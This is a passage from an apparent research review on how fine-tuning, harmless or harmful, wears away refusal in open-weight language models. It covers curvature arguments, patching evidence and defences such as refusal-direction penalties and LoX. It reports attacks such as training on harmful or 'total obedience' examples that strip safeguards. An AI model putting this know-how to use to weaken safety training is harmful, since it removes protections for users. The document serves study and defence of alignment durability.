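With LoRA, overlap showed no clear relation to harm. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions, which makes the original Fisher matrix a poor guide, or that its restricted updates make second-order effects matter more. They tested neither explanation. In Llama, LoRA training on summaries or maths left harmfulness at 1.10, slightly below where it started, so their description of degradation as unavoidable is hard to accept.

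Other measurements cast doubt on initial orthogonality. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, also found that safety gradients lie in a low-rank subspace, but the gradients of ordinary tasks often pointed partly against them. Training on such a task would therefore have a first-order effect, working against safety immediately. Nadaf's results for misalignment also suggest a first-order effect. The first training step predicted how far the margin would later move on different groups of questions, with a correlation of almost 0.8. The same first-step reading predicted about as much movement after 20 steps as after 375. If the drift had kept accelerating, the movement should have been much larger by step 375.

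Zhang and colleagues also report harm at several points in training. After 0, 5, 10 and 20 passes over a coding dataset, Llama-3.1-8B followed 1.5%, 28.5%, 36.4% and 45.0% of malicious instructions, so the growth slowed. Qwen2.5-7B, trained on maths, followed 12.1%, 14.5%, 19.3% and 31.6% at the same points. Its increase over the starting level roughly tripled with each doubling of training, far short of sixteenfold. These figures can't refute a law about early training, because five passes over thousands of examples may already be past that stage. Kalajdzievski's older study, *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024), fitted power laws to the forgetting of general text in Llama 2, but it also left out early training, excluding the first 50 of 260 steps.

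Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closest to observing the drift directly, in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 ordinary instructions with LoRA and tracked how far its weights moved along "danger directions", which they found by training the model on harmful data and subtracting the original weights. The weights moved quickly at first, by about 6 units, while a safety score fell only from 5 to 4. Then the movement slowed and the score dropped below 1. The theory instead predicts drift that starts slowly and speeds up.

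Danger directions aren't the steep directions of the Fisher matrix, so drift along the steep directions may still have accelerated. But the experiment suggests another explanation for sudden failure. Behaviour may stay nearly constant until the weights have moved some distance and then change quickly, even if the weights are slowing down. Chen and colleagues found such plateaus in scores that count each answer as right or wrong, while the same models' log-probabilities changed smoothly. The trait loss in the fourth-power law is a change in log-probability, so the law doesn't directly predict a refusal rate.

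### What curvature implies for repair

Steepness also speeds up training that targets the trait. In the two-weight model, training to minimise the trait loss 50y² moves y towards zero at a rate of 100y. Any displacement shrinks as e^(−100t), so less than 1% of it is left at t = 0.05. Along a direction with curvature 0.01, the same recovery would take 10,000 times as long. So a trait that is easy to damage through a steep direction should also be easy to restore through it, if the damage is small enough for the curvature formula to hold.

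This holds whether the trait is good or bad. If a model's malice rests on a steep direction, a small amount of corrective training should greatly reduce it, and a small amount of bad training afterwards should bring much of it back.

### A toy model of shared and local causes

Curvature doesn't explain why correcting a trait on one topic would correct it on others. A second toy model, again only an illustration, separates a cause that all topics share from causes that belong to a single topic. Let the strength of a trait in context c be

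strength in c = a + b_c

where a is the shared part and b_c is specific to that context. There are four contexts: medicine, law, finance and code. At first a = 1 and every b_c is 0, so the trait has strength 1 everywhere. Someone then trains the model on medical examples until the trait is gone from its medical answers.

If only a can change, it has to fall to 0, and the trait disappears from all four contexts. If a and b_medicine change at the same rate, each falls by 0.5, and training stops because a + b_medicine = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The trait no longer shows in medicine, but the other three contexts keep half of it. If the trait instead has no shared part and consists of four separate causes, with each b_c starting at 1, medical training removes one cause and leaves the other three at full strength.

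| What medical training can change | a afterwards | b_medicine afterwards | Trait in medicine | Trait in each other context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the shared part | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The shared part and the medical part, equally fast | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only the medical part, with no shared part | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second case is the only one in which the shared cause survives and a local patch masks it, so the medical trait is suppressed there rather than removed. Tests on medical questions alone can't reveal this, because the medical answers are identical in all three cases. Tests in the other contexts can reveal it, and so could an internal measurement of a, if someone knew where to look.

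Training on more contexts leaves less of the shared part, a. Each context changes both a and its own b_c, so with k contexts a moves k times as far as any single b_c and ends at 1/(k + 1). After training on all four contexts at once, a = 0.2 and each b_c = −0.2. Tests in those four contexts would show no trait, but the trait would still appear at strength 0.2 in a fifth context that nobody trained on. The amount left also depends on how fast a changes relative to each b_c. In the single-context case, if a changed nine times as fast as b_medicine, only 0.1 of the shared part would remain, and if it changed a ninth as fast, 0.9 would.

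The same arithmetic applies to the trait's return. If only a can change, bad training in finance restores the trait in all four contexts, whereas if the causes are separate, it restores the trait only in finance. A shared cause therefore speeds up both removal and return, because training in one context has the same effect as training in all four. It doesn't necessarily reduce the number of steps needed within that one context.

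In the mixed case, bad training in one domain can bring the trait back in another. After the medical patch, a = 0.5 and b_medicine = −0.5. Suppose that bad training in finance raises the trait there from 0.5 to 1, again moving the shared and local parts equally. Then a rises to 0.75 and b_finance to 0.25, and the trait's strength in medicine rises from 0 to 0.25 without any further training on medicine. Harmless training could also bring the trait back. If it wore the patch away and left a unchanged, the medical trait would return to 0.5.

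The toy model also suggests why a shared trait might be steep. Suppose any change in the strength of a desirable trait counts as damage equal to half the square of the change. Moving a changes all four contexts, so it does four times as much damage as moving one b_c by the same amount. With a thousand contexts, it would do a thousand times as much. A few shared causes can therefore produce the few steep directions that Springer and colleagues start from, and an unrelated update that happens to move a would damage the trait in every context.

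Whether real models contain anything like *a* is an empirical question. Nadaf describes two accounts of emergent misalignment that differ on this point. In the first, training on bad advice about a narrow topic leads the model to revise its estimate of what kind of author it is imitating. The model uses that estimate on every topic, so the change appears everywhere. Such an estimate is close to a shared *a*. In the second, training on the narrow task changes weights that happen to affect other behaviour too, with no common cause in place beforehand. Both accounts predict that misbehaviour spreads to other topics, so we can't tell which is right from the spread alone.

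In the toy model, restoring a trait is by design as easy as removing it, because both change the same number. A real trait also depends on other computations, such as the recognition of harm that leads to a refusal. If fine-tuning damages those too, the trait should take longer to restore than it took to remove.

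## How fast does ordinary fine-tuning wear refusal away?

Researchers have tested these ideas most often on refusal. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a chat model could weaken its refusals even when the new data contained nothing harmful. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that refusal in Llama 2 depended on about 3% of the weights. Freezing those weights protected refusal only against small changes to the model, so the researchers suspected that fine-tuning can create new pathways that bypass the original mechanism. More recent studies have measured how quickly fine-tuning weakens refusal and examined the models' internals to find out why.

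### A hundred harmless examples

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary instructions. Some copies had first received extra refusal training on 256 or 10,000 harmful requests. An AI judge then rated the models' answers to a standard set of harmful requests. The table gives the percentage it rated unsafe, averaged over two runs.

| Model and extra refusal examples | Before | 100 instructions, all weights | 5,000 instructions, all weights | 100 instructions, LoRA | 5,000 instructions, LoRA |
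|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama, 256 | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| Llama, 10,000 | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen, none | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, 256 | 0 | 72.4 | 69.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
| Qwen, 10,000 | 0 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

When fine-tuning could change all the weights, 100 harmless examples were enough to make most answers unsafe. With 256 extra refusal examples, both models started at 0% unsafe answers but ended up worse than the released versions did, so a perfect score beforehand was no sign of durability. In five of the six rows, fine-tuning on 5,000 instructions did slightly less damage than fine-tuning on 100, so nearly all of the loss came early.

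On StrongReject, another set of harmful requests, the released Llama answered safely 45% of the time. Extra refusal training raised this to 90%, and fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions then lowered it to 47%, about where it started. On the main test, fine-tuning went further and removed most of the refusal that the released model already had.

Other abilities held up better than refusal, though less so in Llama. Guo and colleagues trained copies of each model on a science quiz and then on 100 ordinary instructions. Quiz accuracy fell from 90.9% to 77.4% in Llama and from 96.1% to 91.4% in Qwen, an average relative loss of about 10%. On MMLU, a four-option exam covering many subjects, Qwen lost 3 to 5 points but Llama lost 14 to 16, which is at least 30% of its lead over random guessing. Qwen therefore lost little besides refusal, while Llama declined more broadly. After 5,000 instructions,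 Llama scored only 28–31% on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%, so its unsafe answers were by then part of a general decline.

These losses are at the high end of what researchers have found. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same Llama model, which originally gave unsafe answers 1.5% of the time. The rate rose to 7.6% after training on maths problems, 18.5% after database queries and 30.9% after dialogue summaries. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the problem to poor training choices. Gentler training on ordinary instructions cut unsafe answers in Llama 2 from 16% to about 5% without making the model less useful. Keeping a running average of the weights, which holds the model closer to its starting point, cut them to about 3%. One of their three harmless datasets caused almost no unsafe answers.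 These findings and the LoRA results in the table suggest that 100 harmless examples can wipe out refusal, but that the speed depends heavily on how the training is done.

Some safety training survives later training much better. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) taught four open-weight models to act safely while using simulated tools. For example, a model asked to free up disk space should work out that it must not delete important files. Later training on helpfulness alone left 84% of the safety gain in place. Most of these tasks were legitimate requests, so the trait isn't refusal. The training method also penalised large departures from the previous version of the model. Either difference could explain the better result, and Plaut presents the work as a new setting rather than a contradiction of earlier work.

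### Does the new data have to conflict with refusal?

Guo and colleagues report that fine-tuning did comparable damage to refusal whether the samples were random, high in gradient conflict or low in it. Gradient conflict means that the weight changes that improve the new task also make refusals less likely. In Llama, low-conflict samples led to unsafe answers 53–71% of the time, and random ones 63–83%. Gradient conflict is a common explanation for the loss of refusal, but if it were the main cause, low-conflict samples should have been nearly harmless.

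"Comparable" slightly overstates the similarity. The low-conflict samples did less damage in five of six comparisons, once by 29 points, so conflict does seem to increase the damage. But most of the collapse happened even when there was little conflict.

"Low" conflict, however, only means low for that dataset. Zhang and colleagues found that the gradients of ordinary tasks often point partly against safety, so even the mildest examples may have conflicted somewhat with refusal. The choice of data also mattered far more in Springer and colleagues' fully fine-tuned Llama, where instructions selected to break safety raised harmfulness about four times as much as random ones did. Strong conflict is probably not necessary for refusal to collapse, but Guo and colleagues go too far in saying they have ruled it out as the primary cause.

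### A refusal signal that no longer wins

Their explanation is that fine-tuning disrupts how the model turns its representations of harmful content into refusals, but leaves the representations largely intact. The model learns these representations in pretraining, and alignment then teaches it to turn them into refusals.

To test this, they used a logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations at an earlier layer and so gives every word a provisional score. At the point where the answer begins, they computed

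margin = (highest score of any refusal word) − (highest score of any compliance word)

In the aligned model, the refusal score climbed through the late layers until it exceeded the compliance score. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions, the refusal score still climbed, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher, so the refusal score never exceeded it.

The logit lens can't show which layers are responsible. For that, Guo and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the same harmful prompt through the aligned model and the fine-tuned one, copied the aligned model's activations at one layer into the fine-tuned model, and measured how much of the difference this removed:

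effect = (patched margin − fine-tuned margin) / (aligned margin − fine-tuned margin)

If the fine-tuned model's margin were −2 and the aligned model's were 4, a patch that raised the fine-tuned model's margin to 1 would have an effect of 3/6, or 50%. The measured effect grew with depth and reached 96.9% at the last layer. Patching from the fine-tuned model into the aligned one turned the aligned model's margin negative.

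The 96.9% is weak evidence that the damage is in the last layer. After that layer, the model only converts its activations into word scores, so copying those activations copies nearly the whole decision, wherever the damage occurred. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats last-layer patching as a ceiling. It finds that earlier layers can restore refusal and that models without alignment training distinguish harmful from harmless prompts almost as well. The growth with depth is more informative. A patch at an early layer leaves all the later fine-tuned layers in place, and they can still push the answer towards compliance. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports that ordinary fine-tuning disrupts the geometry of refusal most in the middle-to-late layers. The damage therefore seems to lie in the later part of the model, but not necessarily in its last layer.

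The evidence that the model still recognises harm is stronger. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that chat models mainly represent harmfulness at the last token of the user's request, and the decision to refuse a few tokens later, just before the answer begins. They confirmed the difference by asking the models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes, but steering along the refusal direction did not. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests barely changed their internal judgement of harm. This is a harsher test than fine-tuning on harmless instructions, and it suggests that a model can still recognise harm after it stops refusing, even when the training targets refusal directly.

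Such training weakens refusal itself much more. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), the probability that an answer opens with a refusal fell from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07 across five models, and the late layers switched from refusal words to compliant ones.

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) reaches a similar view in a different way. Models' responses to harmful inputs before and after fine-tuning remained highly correlated, while other behaviour diverged. The paper takes this to mean that safety has shifted to less influential parts of the weights. But if models without alignment training can also distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, the ability that survives fine-tuning may come from pretraining. Its survival would then be weak evidence about what alignment added.

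### Was refusal steep to begin with?

Guo and colleagues also looked for where in the weights refusal is most vulnerable. Curvature was more concentrated for refusal than for the science quiz, especially near the output. In the second-to-last layer, the steepest direction accounted for 72% of the curvature for refusal and 22% for the quiz. After extra refusal training had caused the hundredfold flattening described earlier, training on the 100 ordinary instructions raised the curvature again, but only near the output. In the last layer's feedforward block, it rose 11.2-fold for refusal and 1.2-fold for the quiz, while the middle layers continued to flatten. On this account, refusal breaks because it becomes highly sensitive to small weight changes near the output.

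This appears to contradict Springer and colleagues, who describe alignment as sharply curved before any fine-tuning. But they examined only aligned models, so they couldn't tell whether alignment had made refusal steeper. Guo and colleagues compared models before and after alignment, and measured the height of the curvature as well as its concentration.

If alignment lowered the curvatures along three directions from 100, 1 and 1 to 1, 0.01 and 0.01, the top direction would still account for 98% of the total, but the same step along it would do a hundredth of the damage. So refusal can be concentrated in a few directions, as both studies found, even if the curvature along them is low.

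The before-and-after comparison also has problems. The baseline appears to be the released chat model, which already refused most harmful requests, so the flattening reflects a second round of refusal training rather than alignment from scratch. The curvature estimate also depends on how confident the model is. It uses the gradients of the log-probability of fixed refusals, on prompts from the same set used for the extra training. For a single word with probability p, the gradient with respect to that word's score is 1 − p, and the estimate grows with the square of this. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore cuts (1 − p)² a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001.

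Fine-tuning that makes refusals less likely would raise the estimate again, so the sharpening may partly result from lost refusal rather than cause it. Confidence probably isn't the whole explanation, because it should affect all layers about equally, and the middle layers kept flattening.

The flat curvature didn't protect the models. Those trained on 10,000 extra refusal examples still gave unsafe answers 60–68% of the time after fine-tuning on 100 instructions. Curvature at the starting weights describes only the effect of small weight changes, and full fine-tuning probably made much larger ones. This is also a problem for the fourth-power law, which assumes steep directions at the start.

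Two other results suggest that steepness depends on the direction and on the earlier training. *AsFT* describes a "narrow safety basin", in which moving the weights along the line from the unaligned model to the aligned one preserves safety, but moving them at right angles to that line quickly degrades it. Chen and colleagues found most random directions harmless, and almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the line, so only some of the perpendicular directions can be dangerous. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* finds that, in the small model Pythia-70M, curvature plays a larger part in forgetting when the fine-tuning data made up more of the training mix. Two models that refuse equally well might therefore differ in how steeply their refusal declines as the weights move.

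### Recovery from a handful of examples

If fine-tuning leaves the refusal signal in place and only outweighs it, a little training should bring refusal back. Guo and colleagues needed 10 refusal examples to return both models to 0% unsafe answers after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions, and 50 examples after fine-tuning on 5,000.

*Safety at One Shot* reports the same result with a single example, a question about bypassing security checks followed by a short refusal. After training on openly harmful answers, Llama-3.1-8B was unsafe 95.5% of the time, and training on the one example reduced this to 0%. For GPT-4.1, the researchers used ten examples because OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten. The paper attributes the result to the safety gradient having a few dominant directions that point almost exactly against the gradient of harmful training. This fits the earlier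 argument that a trait easily damaged through a few steep directions is also easily repaired through them.

Some refusals came back without further training. When Guo and colleagues made the answer begin with "I'm sorry", unsafe answers fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama model with 256 extra refusal examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one with 10,000. They argue that a fixed opening adds no knowledge about safety, so the knowledge must have survived the fine-tuning. But even a model without safety training would tend to follow an apology with a refusal, because refusals usually follow such apologies in ordinary text. Without a never-aligned model for comparison, it's hard to say how much of the drop comes from surviving alignment.

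A model that refused everything would also score 0%, and multiple-choice exams might not reveal the problem. The repaired Llama in *Safety at One Shot* still solved 84.9% of maths problems, the same share as before the repair, which is reassuring. Guo and colleagues' repairs also mostly preserved other abilities. The exception was BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, where the Llama and Qwen models with 10,000 extra refusal examples lost 11 and 13 points, respectively, when repaired after full fine-tuning on 5,000 instructions.

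The level to which refusal returned is better evidence that the original refusal mechanism survived than the speed of its return. Refusing is a simple behaviour, and a model that had never done it might also learn it from ten examples. Harmful training had made Llama, Qwen and Mistral-7B unsafe more than 95% of the time. The same single example then brought them to 0%, 10% and 16%, each below its original rate of 1.5%, 12% and 24%. If the models had learned refusal afresh, there would be no obvious reason for each to end up so close to its original rate.

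## Can refusal be kept by protecting its direction?

Guo and colleagues describe a model that still recognises harm but no longer turns that recognition into refusals, so it has lost only part of what it needs to refuse. If that part depends on a few directions, preventing fine-tuning from changing them should help preserve refusal. Some researchers have tried this by constraining the fine-tuning itself, and others by strengthening the model beforehand.

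### Holding the refusal direction in place

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, first measured how far the refusal direction moves during fine-tuning. They computed it at every layer as a difference of means between harmful and harmless instructions, before training and at several points during it, and used cosine similarity to compare each new direction with the original. They trained Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B for ten passes over a mixture of 16,659 reasoning problems and ordinary dialogues. In all three models, the direction turned most during the first pass and more slowly afterwards, and drifted strongly in the layers near the output.

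To limit the drift, Du and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = task loss + α Σ |r·h_t − r·h₀|

Here r is the original refusal direction, h₀ is the original model's activation for a token, and h_t is the current model's activation for the same token. The sum runs over all layers and all tokens of the training answers. If r·h was 2 in the original model and is now 5, the penalty grows by 3. Changes in the activation at right angles to r do not affect the penalty.

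With α at 0.1 or 0.2, training improved the models' reasoning as much as usual. Raising α to 1 or 2 for the whole run made the models safer, but they learned less of the task. Most of the drift came early, so Du and colleagues then tried a strong penalty for the first few passes and none after that. They also tried adding 1,000 safety examples. For each model, the table gives the percentage of harmful requests that got past its refusals, averaged over six test sets, and then its accuracy on reasoning problems, also in percent.

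| Fine-tuning | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 / 41.6 | 5.7 / 73.6 | 18.9 / 63.4 |
| Ordinary | 61.2 / 66.0 | 71.3 / 76.6 | 69.1 / 75.0 |
| Light penalty throughout | 28.8 / 66.2 | 62.7 / 76.4 | 36.3 / 74.8 |
| Strong penalty early, then none | 20.5 / 66.4 | 37.9 / 77.0 | 33.5 / 75.6 |
| Strong penalty early, plus safety examples | 12.9 / 67.0 | 9.2 / 76.2 | 17.6 / 76.0 |

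The early penalty kept working after the researchers removed it. This would be surprising if training bent into the sensitive directions only later, as Springer and colleagues theorize, although their theory is about weights rather than activations. The early phase also added about four extra training passes for the Llama models and sixteen for Qwen2, or half as many with the safety examples.

It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from the refusal direction. In Llama 2, ordinary fine-tuning with the same safety examples let 35.3% of harmful requests through, and adding the penalty lowered this further, to 12.9%. Du and colleagues don't report that comparison for Llama 3 or Qwen2, but they do report results for a rival method, SWAT. It shifts learning towards parts of the model that affect safety less, and it doesn't use the refusal direction. With the same safety examples, SWAT let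 through 11.0% of harmful requests in Llama 3 and 20.9% in Qwen2, close to the penalty's results. A penalty along a random direction would have been a useful control.

*RefusalGuard* protects a subspace spanned by several refusal directions rather than a single direction. It freezes the original weights, learns small edits to the activations, and penalises the part of each edit that lies in that subspace. After training on ten harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B complied with 1–3% of harmful requests, compared with 68–75% after LoRA. On another measure, which appears to be the share of answers with the highest harmfulness rating, they still scored 21–35%. Llama solved 67% of maths problems, compared with 76% after LoRA, and Gemma solved 60%, compared with 71%. Some of these differences from LoRA may come from editing activations rather than from the penalty.

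### Strengthening refusal in advance

These penalties work only if whoever runs the fine-tuning applies them. A developer could instead repair the model afterwards. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes writing the original model's refusal direction back into the fine-tuned weights. But someone who wants an unsafe model has no reason to repair it, so *LoX* (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes the model before anyone else can fine-tune it.

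They aligned a base version of Llama-2-7B on between 22,500 and 65,600 examples, then subtracted the base weights from the aligned ones to get a change Δ for each matrix. If the columns of U are the top k directions from a singular value decomposition of Δ, the part of the change along them is UUᵀΔ. Adding only the part along the top three to six directions to each base matrix made the model about as safe as the fully aligned one.

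Perin and colleagues then asked how much of this part survives training on maths problems. They measured its share of the total change from the base model:

R = ‖UUᵀΔ‖ / ‖Δ‖

They computed R after alignment and again after the maths training, when Δ included both changes. For the top ten directions, R fell from 0.43 to 0.17 in the model with 22,500 alignment examples, and from 0.39 to 0.22 in the model with 65,600. The first model kept 39% of its original share and the second kept 56%. The second was also safer after the maths training, with 15% unsafe answers compared with 33% for the first. The 33% is uncertain, since the paper's detailed results give 53% for the same model and another table gives 47%, but the second model is safer whichever figure is used.

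The share can fall even if fine-tuning erases nothing. Suppose alignment changed the weights by 3 units within the safety subspace and 4 outside it, for a total length of 5 and a share of 0.6. If fine-tuning adds 12 units at right angles to both, the total length becomes 13 and the share drops to 3/13, or 0.23, although the original 3 units are unchanged. The correlation also comes from four models that received different amounts of alignment data, which could affect both the share and the safety.

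The extension itself is a better test, because it changes the safety part directly:

W_LoX = W_aligned + α UUᵀΔ

where Δ is again the change due to alignment alone. For the model with 65,600 examples, Perin and colleagues used six directions and α = 1.25, which makes the change along those directions 2.25 times as large. This requires no further training. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers after later fine-tuning.

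| Later fine-tuning data | Without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 11 | 0 |
| Alpaca instructions | 32 | 9 |
| Dolly instructions | 52 | 7 |
| 100 harmful answers | 63 | 9 |
| 10 examples of total obedience | 84 | 42 |

The model learned maths almost as well with LoX (36.5% accuracy) as without it (37.1%). But the 42% in the last row is the average of three runs that gave 12%, 38% and 77%. The method was also less reliable on other models. In the Llama model with 22,500 alignment examples, it reduced unsafe answers only from 69% to 56% after Alpaca training, and increased them from 69% to 81% after obedience training. In two versions of Mistral-7B, it reduced unsafe answers after Alpaca training by just 3 points.

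Even before fine-tuning, the method lowered the main Llama model's helpfulness from 2.08 to 1.79 on a five-point scale, and the model answered some harmful requests with only "No". At α = 1.5, it began to write broken sentences. Extending the whole alignment change instead of its top directions broke the model sooner.

Perin and colleagues explain the benefit by mapping unsafe answers across a slice of the weight space. The aligned model sits in a narrow valley, and LoX moves it to a flatter area further from the unsafe region. Guo and colleagues' extra refusal training also reduced the curvature but gave little protection, so flatness close to the starting weights isn't enough. Distance from the unsafe region may matter more. If later training weakens refusal by roughly a fixed amount, a model that starts further away can lose that amount and still refuse.

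### Is there a separate safety subspace?

Many defences depend on separating the safety-relevant part of a model from the rest. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025), for instance, freezes the weight components most involved in processing harmful prompts and trains the others. Ponkshe and colleagues argue that the two parts can't be cleanly separated.

In their first test, they found that the same directions amplify both useful and harmful learning. They fine-tuned aligned models on either maths problems or harmful answers, then kept only the part of each update that lay along the directions alignment had changed most, or along an equal number of random directions. They conclude that the model is sensitive in general to changes along the most-changed directions.

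The results are less symmetrical than that conclusion suggests. In Llama-2-7B, the top quarter of directions raised the harmfulness score from 1.74 to 2.34, while a random quarter raised it only to 1.91. For maths, the top quarter raised accuracy from 20% to 24%, and the random quarter raised it to 23%. The top directions also had little or no advantage for maths in Qwen2.5-7B, but they had a clear one in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, where accuracy rose from 13% to 21% with them and to 16% without them. Useful learning overlaps with safety, but apparently less in the two larger models.

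The second test is closer to what a defence has to do. Ponkshe and colleagues mixed 20% harmful answers into the maths data, then removed the part of the resulting update that lay along the top alignment directions. Harmfulness and maths ability fell together. Removing random directions instead reduced harmfulness at about the same rate and hurt maths less.

Next, they compared the main directions of different updates. If safety had its own subspace, alignment and harmful training should move the weights along the same lines, in opposite directions. But harmful training overlapped most with maths training. Both started from the same aligned model and used similar settings, which might partly explain the overlap. The shared starting point can't explain all of it, because when the researchers trained base models only on safe answers, the resulting update overlapped most with later maths training,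 not with later harmful training.

In the last test, Ponkshe and colleagues collected activations for maths prompts and two sets of harmful prompts, and compared the directions that accounted for most of the activations' size. The directions for the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those for maths.

This test could easily miss a refusal direction. For example, activations might have two entries. The first varies around zero with a typical size of 10 in every set, and the second is 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones. The first entry accounts for about 99% of the squared size in the harmful set and all of it in the harmless set, so the main directions coincide almost perfectly. Yet the second entry separates the two sets without error. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering can control refusal along particular directions in a given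 model, but they claim this doesn't establish a stable subspace that serves only safety.

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, support the objection with a different test. They used ten sets of harmful prompts to locate the weights or neurons responsible for safety, and checked whether the results agreed. In Llama-2-7B, 62% of the neurons found with at least one set were found with all ten. When they excluded neurons that also mattered for ordinary requests, the figure fell to 16%. Ten random selections of a small share of the neurons would still overlap far less than that. So there may be a common core of safety neurons, but most of them also matter for ordinary requests.

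### Protection without a clean separation

Du and colleagues kept refusal largely intact while their models learned to reason, and LoX did something similar for maths. These results don't refute Ponkshe and colleagues, because a direction that is useful for other tasks can still be protected if the model can learn those tasks in another way.

Suppose two weights, x and y, both start at zero. A new task requires x + y = 2, and refusal fails if y exceeds 0.5. Ordinary training moves both weights equally and stops at x = y = 1, which breaks refusal. If a penalty holds y at zero, training can still reach x = 2. The task and refusal are entangled because changing y helps with the task but can break refusal, yet the model can learn the task without changing y. If changing y were the only way to learn the task, no penalty could preserve both the task and refusal. With billions of weights, there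 will often be another way to learn the task, but it may take longer or work less well, which would explain why Du and colleagues' models lost some task performance under the strong penalty.

The same reasoning suggests removing as little of an update as possible. Zhang and colleagues remove only the parts of the task gradient that point against the safety directions, and report that this preserves nearly all of the original safety without hurting task performance. Ponkshe and colleagues' second test removed everything along the top alignment directions, including whatever helped with maths, and did so after training, when the model could no longer learn the maths another way. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) accepts that safety and general learning are entangled in the ordinary weights, and looks for a different way of describing the weights that separates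 them.

It may also matter what exactly a defence holds fixed. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that neither weights nor activations are enough alone. A layer's output changes by roughly

W₀Δh + ΔW h₀

before its nonlinear step, where Δh is the change in its input and ΔW the change in its weights. Protecting one layer's weights does nothing about changes arriving from earlier layers, and protecting activations on sample prompts leaves the weights free to behave differently on others. (If a defence froze every weight, the activations for a given prompt could not change either, so the first half of the argument applies only to partial protection.) Peng and colleagues therefore constrain both. Their weight constraint allows only updates that leave a layer's outputs on known harmful prompts almost unchanged, so it doesn't depend on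 finding directions that serve safety alone. They report the lowest harmfulness among the methods they compared on four models, with little loss of task accuracy.

### Would protected refusal be harder to remove on purpose?

A penalty during training also helps protect against hostile customers when a company sells fine-tuning but keeps the weights private. When Du and colleagues mixed 100 harmful examples into the training data for Llama 2, the model complied with 67.1% of harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning, 39.8% with the early penalty, and 15.2% with the penalty and safety examples. But anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model without the penalty, and Du and colleagues did not test whether a model trained with the penalty resists a later run without it.

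Longer training can also weaken protection. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on harmful answers with each of several older defences. The best one mixes in safety examples designed to make refusal last beyond the first few words. With it, the model complied with 4.6% of malicious instructions after five passes through the data, 10.8% after ten and 26.4% after twenty. Without a defence, it complied with 95.5% after five.

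LoX offers better evidence that durable refusal is harder to remove deliberately, because the protection is in the weights and the attacker can train however they like. Its success against 100 harmful answers suggests that it makes attacks harder, but the obedience results show that it doesn't do so dependably. Perin and colleagues point out that a negative α would weaken alignment instead. That requires the unaligned base model, and an attacker who has that model has little need to weaken the aligned one.

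The formula does not depend on whether the trait is good. If Δ were the change that made a model malicious, extending its top directions might make the malice harder to train away, though Perin and colleagues did not test this. LoX strengthens the same six directions in each matrix rather than spreading refusal over more directions, so refusal in the main Llama model became more durable while remaining just as concentrated.

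## Do models move along trait directions as they are fine-tuned?

LoX and the other defences aim to preserve a good trait. Fine-tuning can also make a model more malicious, more flattering or more likely to invent facts. To track such changes, researchers identify a trait direction before fine-tuning and measure how far the model moves along it.

### Measuring drift

The usual method is to run the same prompts through the model before and after training and average its activations at one layer each time. The drift is the part of the difference that lies along the trait direction:

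drift = d · (h̄_after − h̄_before)

Here h̄ is an average activation, and d comes from the original model. Take d = (0.6, 0, 0.8) from the three-number example, and suppose training moves the average activation from (2, 3, 1) to (4, 1, 3). The reading along d rises from 2 to 4.8, so the drift is 2.8. The whole shift, (2, −2, 2), has a length of about 3.5, because it also includes movement at right angles to d, which the drift does not include.

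Training may also rotate the direction, so that a difference of means computed afterwards gives a different direction. Du and colleagues measured this kind of change for refusal. Measuring drift along a fixed d can't detect it, because d is the direction computed before training.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that training can move a model along a particular direction, in an experiment where the researchers chose the direction. They steered one model along a vector and trained a second model on its output. Within 1,000 steps, the second model's activations had shifted in a similar direction, with a similarity above 0.5 for every trait. With full fine-tuning, the similarity was lower, but above 0.3. Random vectors also transferred to the second model, so a model can move along a direction that has no recognisable meaning.

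### Monitoring, screening and preventative steering

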